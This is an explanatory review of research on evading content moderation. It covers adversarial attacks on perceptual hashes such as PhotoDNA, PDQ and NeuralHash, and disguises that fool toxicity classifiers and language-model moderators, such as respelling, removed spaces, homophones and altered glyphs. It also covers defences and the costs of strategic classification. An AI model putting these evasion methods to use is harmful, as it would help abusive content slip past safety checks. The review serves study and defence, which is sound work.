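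Forced matches can do a different kind of harm. Someone could send altered pictures to an innocent person, or flood a platform's reviewers with false alarms. A government could spread altered protest photos and see whose devices report a match. When a platform scans files on its own servers, a human reviewer can look at the picture and dismiss the match. But according to Prokos and colleagues, providers often ban users they have reported even when the police find that the match was false.

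### Hiding a listed image

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye attacked PDQ, two versions of an older hash called pHash, and two simpler hashes. They assumed generous black-box access, in which the attacker can see the hash of any image as often as he likes.

The researchers took 10,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, and hid all of them from every hash, except for one image that one of the simple hashes still matched. This held even at thresholds far looser than a platform would use, such as 90 bits for PDQ.

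The researchers measured the average visible change per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. At the loosest thresholds, a change of 0.10 or less was enough to defeat PDQ for 73% of images and the other hashes for 84–100%. The researchers call such changes imperceptible, which seems overstated for a tenth of the full brightness range, but the pictures remained easy to recognise.

They also proved that in hashes built like PDQ and pHash, the measurements can't change more than the shrunken picture does, until the hash rounds them to bits. An attacker can't get past a threshold of T by changing the shrunken picture by less than T in total. This limit gives little protection, because small changes to each pixel add up to a large total. For one version of pHash, the loosest threshold they tested corresponds to a change of only 0.05 per pixel.

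Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted Apple's NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them white-box access to it. They tested 10,000 images and managed to change the hashes of 98–100% of them, depending on which parts of the image they let themselves alter. The alterations were almost invisible. The altered images averaged at least 0.998 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical.

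However, Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful if even one of the 96 bits changed. Changing one bit defeats only a system that requires identical fingerprints. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple's published documents indicate that its system would also have accepted near matches. In a harder and more informative test, Struppek and colleagues tried to change more than half of the bits, and succeeded with every image, at an average similarity of 0.96.

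There was less early evidence that PhotoDNA could be evaded. Prokos and colleagues published an altered photo of a boat that was still clear, although its hash was well past their threshold for a match. They didn't give a success rate. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered all 50 of their test images enough to evade PhotoDNA, PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash. They ran each hash on their own computers, so they could make as many attempts as they liked.

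They measure visible change with LPIPS, a scale designed to follow human perception, on which identical pictures score 0. The averages were about 0.2 for three of the hashes and nearly 0.5 for PDQ. Both this team and Jain's found that PDQ required the most visible change.

In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that gives the same outputs as the secret algorithm on a large set of test images. They could then alter images to avoid detection or force false matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or close to 100%.

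### Making a harmless image match

Prokos and colleagues focused on forced matches. Their attacker has to know a listed fingerprint but doesn't need the image it came from. The team took 30 random pairs of ImageNet photos and tried to make the first photo in each pair match the second photo's fingerprint.

All 30 attempts against PDQ succeeded. For PhotoDNA, the paper's text reports 17 successes out of 30, while its tables list success rates of 83–90% for different versions of the attack. Each PhotoDNA attempt took about four hours.

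The PDQ result depends on a very loose threshold of 90 bits, which the researchers chose because no two of the 157 different photos in their calibration set were closer than 92. In one example, the attack moved a harmless picture only 24 bits closer to its target, from 112 bits away to 88. When the researchers moved another picture to within 38 bits, its quality was already much worse, and it still would not have matched at the recommended threshold of 30. PhotoDNA was more vulnerable, since one picture was only slightly degraded even when its fingerprint was far closer to the target than the threshold required.

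Zhang and colleagues forced matches for all 50 of their pairs on PDQ, PhotoDNA and pHash, and for 92–98% on NeuralHash. Their PhotoDNA threshold was even looser, at 3,855 compared with the other team's 1,800. Both teams say they derived their thresholds from the same 157 photos, but neither paper explains why the thresholds differ. A looser threshold makes it easier to force a match and harder to hide an image, so it weakens their forced-match result on PhotoDNA and strengthens their hiding result.

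In a separate comparison at 1,800, the attack by Zhang's team took half an hour on an ordinary processor, while the earlier attack took four hours on a graphics card. But the changes Zhang's team made to the picture were more than twice as large.

Struppek and colleagues used white-box access to NeuralHash to alter 10,000 images, and gave 91% of them exactly the same fingerprint as a listed picture. They made the task easier by matching each image to the closest of about 20,000 listed fingerprints. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 on SSIM, and most had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous. One altered photo, of a protest march, looked almost unchanged.

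### Why one team found the hashes robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argue that earlier researchers criticised these hashes unfairly by ignoring realistic limits on attackers. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet photos with black-box access. An attack could request at most 5,000 fingerprints and had to change the picture by less than 0.1 per pixel. An image counted as hidden only if at least 30% of the bits in its fingerprint differed from the original's.

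Their own results don't support the general conclusion. The best attack hid 92% of images from PhotoDNA and 28% from NeuralHash within all of these limits. Only PDQ resisted the attacks, with at most 1% of images hidden. The team's results therefore agree with the others' on PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash.

The results for PDQ do conflict, and a comparison with Jain and colleagues explains most of the difference. The middle column counts only the images from Jain and colleagues that stayed within a similar limit on visible change.

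| | Jain and colleagues | The same, with visible change limited | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per image | Up to 8 million | Up to 8 million | Up to 5,000 |
| Largest change per pixel | No fixed limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bits that had to change, out of 256 | More than 90 | More than 90 | At least 77 |
| Images hidden from PDQ | 100% | 73% | 1% at most |

The stricter definition of success can't explain the gap, because Jain's team met an even stricter one. Limiting the visible change reduces the success rate from 100% to 73%. The number of queries must explain most of the remaining drop, from 73% to 1%, though the two teams' attacks also differed.

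Different limits also explain the results on forced matches. Madden and colleagues accepted a match only if at most about 10% of the bits differed, which is close to the recommended threshold for PDQ, and none of their attacks succeeded. They report that the attack on PDQ by Prokos and colleagues used about 600,000 queries and changed the picture by 0.42 per pixel, more than four times the change they allowed in their own tests.

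A limit of 5,000 queries is generous for someone who can test an image only by uploading it, because each upload of an illegal picture would risk a police report. But PDQ is public and a working copy of PhotoDNA leaked in 2021, so an attacker can make all the attempts at home and upload only the final version. Madden and colleagues ran copies of all three hashes themselves and write that slow software limited how many queries they could make, so the 5,000 limit partly reflects the speed of their software.

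An attacker who practises at home still doesn't know the platform's threshold for a match. Jain and colleagues think the attacker could change an image enough to push its hash well beyond any plausible threshold, since their attack worked even at very loose ones.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can also manage without a copy of the hash function. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's devices, cites work in which Hao and colleagues hid images from scanning on a server using only limited queries. It adds that a change that defeats one hash is likely to defeat others. This doesn't always hold for changes meant to force a match. Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ and altered images to force matches on the imitation, but none of those images produced a match with the real hashes.

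### What a looser threshold would cost

A platform could try to catch altered images by accepting looser matches. Jain and colleagues estimated how many images this would flag on WhatsApp, where users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, if each was checked against a database of 100,000 listed images. The table gives their figures for PDQ.

| Threshold, in bits | Harmless images flagged per day |
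|---|---|
| 30 | About 5 million |
| 70 | About 7 million |
| 85 | About 135 million |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion |

With a threshold of 90 bits, PDQ would flag more than a third of all the images people sent, and the attack still worked on every image. With 500,000 images in the database, 23% of the altered images matched an entry other than their original, but only because so many images of any kind matched something at that threshold.

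The first figure in the table is probably too high. The estimate assumes that no two ImageNet photos look alike, so any real duplicates count as false matches. The estimates for PDQ, pHash and a third hash are all about 5 million at their strictest thresholds, as one would expect if all three were finding the same duplicates. The steep rise after 70 bits is harder to attribute to duplicates, because unrelated pictures begin to match at those distances.

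PhotoDNA has a similar problem even when nobody is attacking it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 200,000 celebrity portraits, including at least 4,629 that they judged to be copies or near-copies of others. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24% of the expected matches and wrongly matched one pair. At 175, it missed 18% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. (These thresholds use a different distance measure from the 1,800 above.) The miss rates may somewhat overstate how often PhotoDNA misses copies, because the researchers also counted separate photos of a person in nearly the same pose as expected matches.

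Adding altered images to the database doesn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 images. The fingerprints of an image's altered versions typically differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so a platform that listed one version would often miss another.

### DualShield and other defences

Madden and colleagues propose randomly flipping 10% of a fingerprint's bits to make the attacker's feedback less reliable. In their test, this reduced the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But it would also make ordinary copies harder to match. A thumbnail's PDQ fingerprint differs from the original's by 7.2% on average, or about 18 bits. Flipping a random 10% would raise the difference to about 40 bits, which exceeds the recommended threshold, so the platform would need a looser one.

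*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thoroughly tested defence called DualShield, which has two parts and works with existing neural-network hashes. The first part, smoothing, happens when someone uploads a picture. The system adds random noise to both the upload and the listed image, compares them, repeats this many times and takes the majority decision. A change that only just gets the picture past the threshold will then often fail.

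The second part, hardening, happens before an image is published. The platform slightly alters the image so that later copies will match more reliably, then publishes and lists only the altered version. An attacker who downloads it therefore starts with an image that is already harder to hide.

The researchers tested eight hashes on three collections of images, with three limits on how much an attack could change an image. The table gives averages over all of them. The white-box attackers knew about the defence as well as the hash.

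| | White-box attacks that succeeded | Black-box attacks that succeeded | Average guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

With both parts in place, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest limit and 30.8% at the largest, where the damage to the picture was much more visible.

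The false-match rate hardly changed, and for most of the hashes it stayed at or near zero. One hash, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures with and without DualShield, so its perfect score against attacks is meaningless. Excluding C-PDQ, the average success rate of white-box attacks with both defences would be 13.5%.

The guaranteed radius is the size of change that provably can't turn a match into a non-match, whatever method the attacker uses. DualShield calculates it as

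R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. R is zero when p is 50% and 1.28σ when p is 90%. The system estimates p from a limited number of comparisons, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty. Seven of the eight hashes have the same average radius, 0.2993, which is probably close to the most that this number of comparisons can certify.

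A radius of 0.3 is tiny, because it limits the total change over the whole picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing one pixel by a third of the range would exceed it. The guarantee also doesn't cover cropping or rotation. Tests against known attacks produced the much higher resistance figures in the table, and a better attack might be more effective.

DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary edits. The share of cropped, rotated or otherwise edited copies that escaped one hash, SSCD, rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Hardening can also visibly change pictures. For DINOHash, it changed them by 0.27 on the LPIPS scale of perceptual difference, more than Zhang's attack needed to hide images from PhotoDNA.

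The larger difficulty is that hardening works only if the platform handles an image before anyone else can copy it. A platform can do this for a photographer's new picture but not for abuse imagery already circulating. Only smoothing is available for such images, and 43.8% of white-box attacks succeeded when smoothing was used alone. The researchers also did not test the actual PhotoDNA or PDQ, only neural-network hashes trained to resemble them.

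### Secret algorithms and Apple's plan

Microsoft has tried to protect PhotoDNA by keeping it secret. Organisations that use it must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the owners of hash databases guard those too. Secrecy helps while it lasts, because attackers must test images on a live platform. The case for secrecy weakened when PhotoDNA leaked, and weakened further when Deryck and colleagues described its mathematics. CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed at least some of the Deryck team's attacks affect the version now in use.

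Prokos and colleagues argue that keeping a perceptual hash's design secret is a brittle form of security and that outsiders should examine these designs. But they withheld their own attack code from the public and told Microsoft and Facebook about their findings.

The hash is even harder to keep secret if it runs on people's own devices, as Apple planned for NeuralHash in 2021. An iPhone would have checked each photo being uploaded to iCloud against an encrypted database. Apple could have decrypted the matching photos only after an account reached a set number of matches.

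Researchers soon extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices and deliberately created different images with matching hashes. Critics also feared that governments would press Apple to search for other material, such as political dissent. Apple withdrew its scanning plan, but Britain and the European Union have since considered similar scanning in encrypted messaging.

Forced matches are more serious on an encrypted service because a match exposes a private picture that the company could not otherwise see. If the company already holds users' photos on its servers, a reviewer's check of a false match reveals nothing new to it.

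Requiring several matches protects against accidental ones, but Jain and colleagues found that it does little against people who deliberately alter images to avoid detection. They modelled one user who sends 1,000 harmless images and another who sends 900 harmless images and 100 altered illegal ones. With PDQ, the two users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the system flagged altered illegal images about as rarely as harmless ones.

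### Evidence of real attacks

These experiments show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often anyone does it. Jain, Struppek, Prokos, Madden, Zhang and their colleagues all tested their own copies of the hashes on ordinary photos instead of illegal ones. The edited Christchurch videos show that people do try to defeat matching, but Facebook's account describes editing and re-recording, not changes computed against a particular hash.

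Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier attacks posed little real-world threat, because they worked only in individual cases or took too much computing. Since the PhotoDNA attacks of 2026, the amount of computing required is largely no longer an obstacle, at least for someone with the mathematical skill to reproduce them.

Most people who want to hide a picture may not need computed changes, since ordinary crops and borders already defeat some hashes. But a computed change leaves the picture looking almost the same.

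Platforms' figures are unlikely to show how common these attacks are, because a successfully hidden image produces no match to count. Forced matches should be easier to notice where people review each match, because the reviewer would see a harmless picture, perhaps with odd patches of colour, next to a completely different listed image.

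## How trained classifiers fail on disguised content

Hash matching can recognise only material that somebody has already listed, so platforms rely on trained classifiers for new material. These classifiers often miss disguised posts, sometimes because their training examples contained nothing like the disguise, and sometimes because the meaning depends on something they don't receive, such as an earlier message, a song or a community's private joke. More training examples can teach a classifier a new spelling, but they can't enable one that receives only text to take account of a song.

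### From words to a score

A simple text classifier splits a post into pieces and gives each piece a weight learned from labelled examples. It adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, often with a logistic function. As an invented example, suppose a classifier starts from −3 and has learned a weight of 4.5 for "idiot" and 0 for "you", "are" and "an". "You are an idiot" then totals 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. If someone writes "idiiot" instead, a classifier that works with whole words doesn't have that word in its vocabulary. If it gives unknown words a weight of 0, the score falls to 0.05.

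Other classifiers use short runs of characters. Split into runs of three, "idiot" becomes "idi", "dio" and "iot". If each has a weight of 1.5, the original sentence still scores 0.82. Misspelling the word as "idiiot" keeps two of the three runs, so the sentence's score falls only to 0.50.

Neural networks such as BERT, a language model from Google, turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, adjust those numbers to fit the surrounding words, and then calculate a score. The adjustment helps them distinguish "kill time" from "kill him". Image classifiers also calculate a score, starting from the colour and brightness of pixels.

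### Google's Perspective

In early 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, which scores how "toxic" a comment is. They trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. A public website showed the score for anything a visitor typed, so anyone could reword a comment and see how much each change lowered its score.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's website and altered the offensive words by doubling or swapping letters, or by adding full stops or spaces. The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%. Adding "not" to the original phrases reversed the meaning of most of them but lowered the average only to 76%. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. The scores evidently depended much more on the insulting words than on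 what the sentence said about anyone.

The test used only nine phrases, and the researchers could keep trying changes until one worked. Perspective was fairly resistant to random misspellings, but a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so people could reuse it.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues retested the same altered phrases in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). All nine scored much higher than in 2017, between 38% and 94%, apparently because Google had updated Perspective. The researchers then removed the spaces between words and added the word "love", which lowered all nine scores to 37% or less. Perspective labelled scores below 40% "unlikely to be considered toxic".

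Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from published research and altered the hateful posts in their test data. The table gives F1 scores on hateful posts for two of the detectors, before and after the researchers retrained them on altered examples.

| | Character-based detector | Word-based neural detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered posts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
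| The same, after retraining | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The two character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and the five word-based ones on tweets, so the training data may explain part of the difference. The zero occurs because a post without spaces is a single unknown word to a word-based detector. Retraining helps only if exactly the same post turns up again.

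Even without disguise, these detectors did badly on unfamiliar material. The six that sorted posts into two classes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on test posts from their own dataset, but 0.11 to 0.51 on posts from other datasets.

### Testing one weakness at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test cases to find out which kinds of sentence a hate speech detector gets wrong. They chose which kinds to test partly by interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at charities and campaign groups. The cases are grouped into 29 tests, 18 with hateful statements and 11 with acceptable statements that look similar. They ran the tests on two versions of BERT, on Perspective and on a commercial product called SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

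| | Two BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: plainly stated | 89 and 91 | 99 | 8 |
| Hateful: numbers for letters | 48 and 44 | 68 | 16 |
| Hateful: spaces between letters | 44 and 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Acceptable: a hateful statement negated | 13 and 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Acceptable: hate quoted to condemn it | 27 and 33 | 16 | 80 |

SiftNinja did well on the acceptable statements because it flagged almost nothing. Perspective caught nearly all the plain hatred and most of the disguised hatred, but it also flagged 96% of statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". It was therefore also likely to flag someone who condemned an abusive post by quoting it.

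Perspective's results on altered spellings look much better than in 2017, although Röttger and colleagues did not search for changes that would fool it. The problem with negation remained. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since the first attack, which fits the evidence on negation better than the evidence on spelling. It also notes that Google's documentation advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation, because the models made too many errors.

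*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended this kind of test to ten languages. It adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, because people can't disguise words in their scripts in quite the same ways as in English.

### What language models changed

The older classifiers needed labelled examples of what they were meant to detect. A large language model can apply a rule written in plain language with few or no examples, and its training text probably included many common respellings. This helps explain why respelling words did so little to disguise content from the seven models in the COVID-19 experiment.

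*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) compared two conventional classifiers with three language models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language. The classifiers, which were trained on these posts, were right about 68% of the time when the test posts came from different keywords than the training posts. The language models were right 79–82% of the time when given only four examples, and 83–84% when the prompt also described 11 ways of disguising a meaning. With some less complete lists, the models did worse than with no list.

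Even with the best prompt, the models found only 59–66% of the individual coded expressions. The researchers had collected many of the posts by searching for terms from earlier studies, which the models may have seen in training. The task was also to spot coded language, not violations, and a platform that removed every coded post would remove the drugs worker's video along with the dealer's.

Disguises based on sound are harder to detect. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments for *Lost in Pronunciation* from RedNote, a Chinese social network, in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half were offensive, and the rest were mostly wordplay or typing mistakes. One offensive comment reads as "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy".

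GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged only six of the others. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed 114. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its misses to 157. In the researchers' example, it read the comment as a statement about a building and concluded that it was not offensive. Giving it the pronunciation in Latin letters as well as the original characters reduced its misses to 125 but added three false positives. The models did worst when the replacement was another Chinese character, perhaps because the result can look like an ordinary sentence, while Latin letters in the middle of a Chinese word look odd.

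In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that odd-looking text also causes trouble for 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers broke Chinese characters into their visible parts or swapped those parts for similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without any context identified 99% of them.

On average, the alterations raised the models' miss rate on harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the rate at which the models wrongly flagged other posts by 4.7 points, so the models may have treated strange writing as suspicious in itself. When the researchers altered characters throughout a post, the miss rate rose by 12.5 points. Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly.

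When the posts were altered, the models lost 24% of their correct decisions on the original posts, but their overall accuracy fell by only five points because the alterations also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Some of this instability may come from borderline posts. In a smaller, balanced set, the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the original posts, and the human annotators often disagreed before settling on those labels.

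### Meaning carried by pictures and sound

Even a better text classifier can't judge a video whose meaning also depends on its images and sound. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows an empty bowl while a slow song plays, with lyrics about wanting a perfect body. The on-screen text is the single word "breakfast", and the caption has one hashtag, which has an innocent everyday meaning but is also a code in eating-disorder communities. Each of these is harmless alone, but together they make it fairly clear that the video promotes eating disorders.

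A system that scores the picture, sound and text separately and acts only when one score is high would pass this video, just as a chat filter passes a sentence split over several lines. A system that combines them must also have learned what the images mean to the people who share them. Some communities use pictures of deer to romanticise frailty, a meaning outsiders would probably miss. These associations also change. According to Shaveet and colleagues, images of Korean pop stars became much more common in such videos in the 2020s, so a classifier trained on older examples would have been less likely to connect the two.

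Chu, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *BigTokDetect*, tested how much the extra channels help models detect TikTok videos that promote muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with not being muscular enough. These videos can look much like ordinary fitness videos. For models that couldn't take video directly, they supplied four still frames, a speech transcript, the on-screen text and the caption. Combining these channels improved performance by 5–10% over text alone, and pictures helped most.

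The best model assigned 82.9% of videos to the correct one of six categories, five for harmful themes and one for irrelevant videos. This probably overstates how well it would moderate TikTok, because the irrelevant videos came from popular hashtags on all sorts of subjects. Telling a harmful workout video from a harmless one is harder. The researchers also filtered out music before transcribing speech, so the transcript would have left out a song like the one that plays over the empty bowl.

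### Why old test data hides the loss

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled posts that they kept out of its training. These test posts normally come from the same collection as the training posts, so a disguise missing from the training posts is likely to be missing from the test posts too.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the violations in such a test. Later, a fifth of violating posts use a new disguise, and the classifier catches only 20% of those. It now catches 76% of violations on the platform, but it still scores 90% on the old test. Average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem even on fresh posts, because if one post in a thousand breaks a rule, this drop lowers accuracy by only 0.014 percentage points.

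*HALTT* (2026), a project on how hateful vocabulary changes, reports that studies consistently find classifiers perform much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) examined whether standard tests predict how well models handle changing language. They ranked 20 models on four fixed hate-speech tests and again on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. The correlations between the two sets of rankings were between −0.15 and −0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 20 models, these figures are too uncertain to show that models with high scores on fixed tests do worse on changing language, but they provide no evidence that those models do better.

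GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, but most of that drop could be because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. Their share fell from about 50% to 30%, judging by the scores of a model that appears to have called every post harmless. If GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of the others in both years, its score would still have fallen to about 0.63.

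A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined word with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of the sentence pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%.

### Retraining and its delays

Once a platform knows about a new disguise, it can collect posts the classifier missed, have people label them, retrain the classifier and check the new version for false positives.

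Collecting the posts is slow because nothing marks them as missed. In the earlier example of 100 million posts, the classifier missed 10,000 violations. If 5% of those, or 500 posts, used the new disguise, reviewers choosing posts at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one. User reports help, but people who understand a code may want to see the post and therefore not report it. Platforms can search for known terms, but this finds few posts that rely on pictures or unfamiliar codes.

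To get round this, Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury, in *EDTT*, collected 120 TikTok videos promoting eating disorders, half from the app's recommendations and half from searches. TikTok had removed about 26 of them by the time of the analysis.

Labelling requires people who understand the disguise. Chu and colleagues recruited 16 specialists and had two of them label each of about 2,200 videos, then discuss their disagreements. Shaveet and colleagues argue that clinicians also need help from people who know the current codes from their own feeds. They point out that academic studies of such videos can take more than one or two years from conception to publication. A platform can work faster, but it needs the same kinds of knowledge. Agarwal and Falade found that ordinary readers can learn to recognise euphemisms, but spotting misused scientific jargon takes an expert.

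A platform can save some of this work by generating disguised copies of posts that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues did this in Korean. Their classifier, trained on ordinary text, scored 95 out of 100 on ordinary posts but 54 on disguised ones. After they retrained it on disguised copies, it scored 90 on disguised posts and 96 on ordinary ones. But the training and test posts used the same disguise rules, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a disguise invented later. The method also suits respellings, which software can generate by rule, better than emoji, because software can't work out which emoji a community will choose next.

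Retraining a classifier on past evasions may do little against new ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of one classifier, trained on successive rounds of examples that people had written to fool it. The first version did better than the three later ones on Reddit posts. In *EvoHarmBench*, a study from Alibaba, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that fixed tests understate how vulnerable language-model moderators are to people who keep revising their posts, and that training small models on past moderation data helped little.

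The retrained classifier also needs testing on innocent posts. If every training example containing "grape" is about rape, the classifier may start to flag recipes. Perspective's website let visitors send feedback on its scores, and Hosseini and colleagues warned that if developers trained on that feedback, a group could submit false labels to teach the system that certain insults were harmless.

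Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. A platform would have to run a new version on about 33,000 acceptable posts without a wrongful flag to be 95% confident that it wrongly flags no more than one in 11,000, as the earlier example required. Enough of those posts would have to be about fruit to catch the mistake with "grape".

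## How platforms respond to evasion

Retraining a classifier deals with one disguise at a time, so platforms also try to make evasion harder. They check different signals, tell senders less, share what they know with one another and send hard cases to better reviewers. Meta, by contrast, now searches less for minor violations. Most of these measures also burden ordinary users, and a model from game theory helps explain why.

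### When disguising a post is worth the trouble

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his input before Jury applies it, but changing it involves a loss to him that depends on the change. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, while Contestant wants to be accepted. He will make whichever change gets him accepted with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than acceptance is worth to him.

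Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to choose students. But parents who learn this can buy an attic full of unread books. The school could then require so many books that faking costs more than a place is worth. Families who already had enough books under the old rule would then have to buy more.

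The same thing can happen in moderation. Suppose a platform scores 400 posts from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be acceptable, and recommends those that score at least 50. There are 100 posts each at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The scores are accurate, so 20 of the posts at 20 are acceptable, 40 of those at 40, and so on. Authors can raise a post's score by rewording it, without changing whether it breaks a rule. Each point takes one unit of effort, and an author will spend up to 25 units of effort to get a post recommended.

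If authors learn to reword their posts, those at 40 will spend 10 units to reach the threshold, but those at 20 would need 30 and won't bother. The platform can stop the authors at 40 by raising its threshold to 70. Authors at 60, whose posts used to pass unchanged, must then spend 10 units to reach it.

| | Nobody rewords, threshold 50 | Authors reword, threshold 50 | Authors reword, threshold 70 |
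|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 400 | 280 | 260 | 280 |
| Violating posts recommended | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Acceptable posts recommended | 140 | 180 | 140 |
| Effort spent on acceptable posts | 0 | 400 | 600 |

The stricter threshold restores the platform's accuracy, but only because the people who wrote 60 acceptable posts now do extra work to get them through moderation.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost as the social burden. It is the average of the lowest cost at which each person who deserves acceptance could obtain it, whether or not that person actually pays:

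B = E[b(x) | y = 1]

Here b(x) is the lowest cost for a person with features x, and y = 1 means the person deserves acceptance. In the example, the burden is 5 units per acceptable post at a threshold of 50, and 14 at a threshold of 70. Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold that makes an institution more accurate under gaming than its ordinary best threshold also raises the social burden. They assume that a larger improvement in score always costs more and that people with the same score face the same costs.

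The burden can also fall unevenly. Some people start with lower scores, like the creator whose reclaimed slur TikTok treated as hate speech, and others find it harder to change. If each point took one group of authors two units instead of one, its burden would be 10 at the lower threshold and 28 at the higher one, and the gap between the groups would grow from 5 to 14. Milli and colleagues prove that such gaps widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this with American credit scores. They recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes instead of automatically choosing the most accurate.

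In the model, people have more information and patience than most do in reality. TikTok creators can't see the classifier, and Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond perfectly in practice. Still, the model suggests that a platform should look for signals that violators can't easily change. A spammer trying to spread a malicious link, for example, can't remove it without defeating the purpose, and an honest review wouldn't contain one. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when people gamed only slightly and the researchers had misjudged how hard it was to change each signal.

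### Longer lists and text normalisation

A platform can make respelling less useful by normalising text, or converting it to a standard form, before checking it. The software might turn digits back into letters, remove punctuation inside words and reduce repeated letters to one. All 255 versions of "thighgap" with one or more letters doubled would then match a single entry on the list. This takes little computing power, so a platform can do it for every post.

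Normalisation doesn't help with "accountant", however, and it can turn one innocent word into another. Reducing repeated letters turns "shoot" into "shot" and "good" into "god". Longer lists can also block innocent words. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, recalls that users of AOL, an early internet service, used creative spellings to get past its profanity filters. As AOL expanded the filters to catch new spellings, Vietnamese users found that they couldn't mention friends named Phuc.

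Both methods work better against old disguises than new ones. Instagram's users produced hundreds of variants of its moderated tags, and if a platform adds each variant to its list only after finding it, the list is always out of date.

An emoji is harder still to put on a list, because most people who use it mean no harm. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* responds to a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave up two posts, and told Meta to audit the training data for its hate-speech systems so that they would better detect abusive uses of emoji. Meta has agreed to do so in full. The audit is a sensible response to a known code, but Meta will have to repeat it as people adopt others.

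### Looking at the account as well as the post

Platforms also look at who is posting and how they behave, because someone can reword a post in seconds but can't quickly build up an account with years of ordinary activity. Meta has expanded systems that analyse patterns of interaction as well as content, according to Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report*.

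Meta (2026) describes an account that someone accessed from a new location before changing the password and editing the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone, but together they suggested a hijacking, which Meta's AI system prevented. Meta also says that systems that detect impersonation helped reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Reports could also fall because fakes became more convincing, but such a large drop probably reflects some real improvement.

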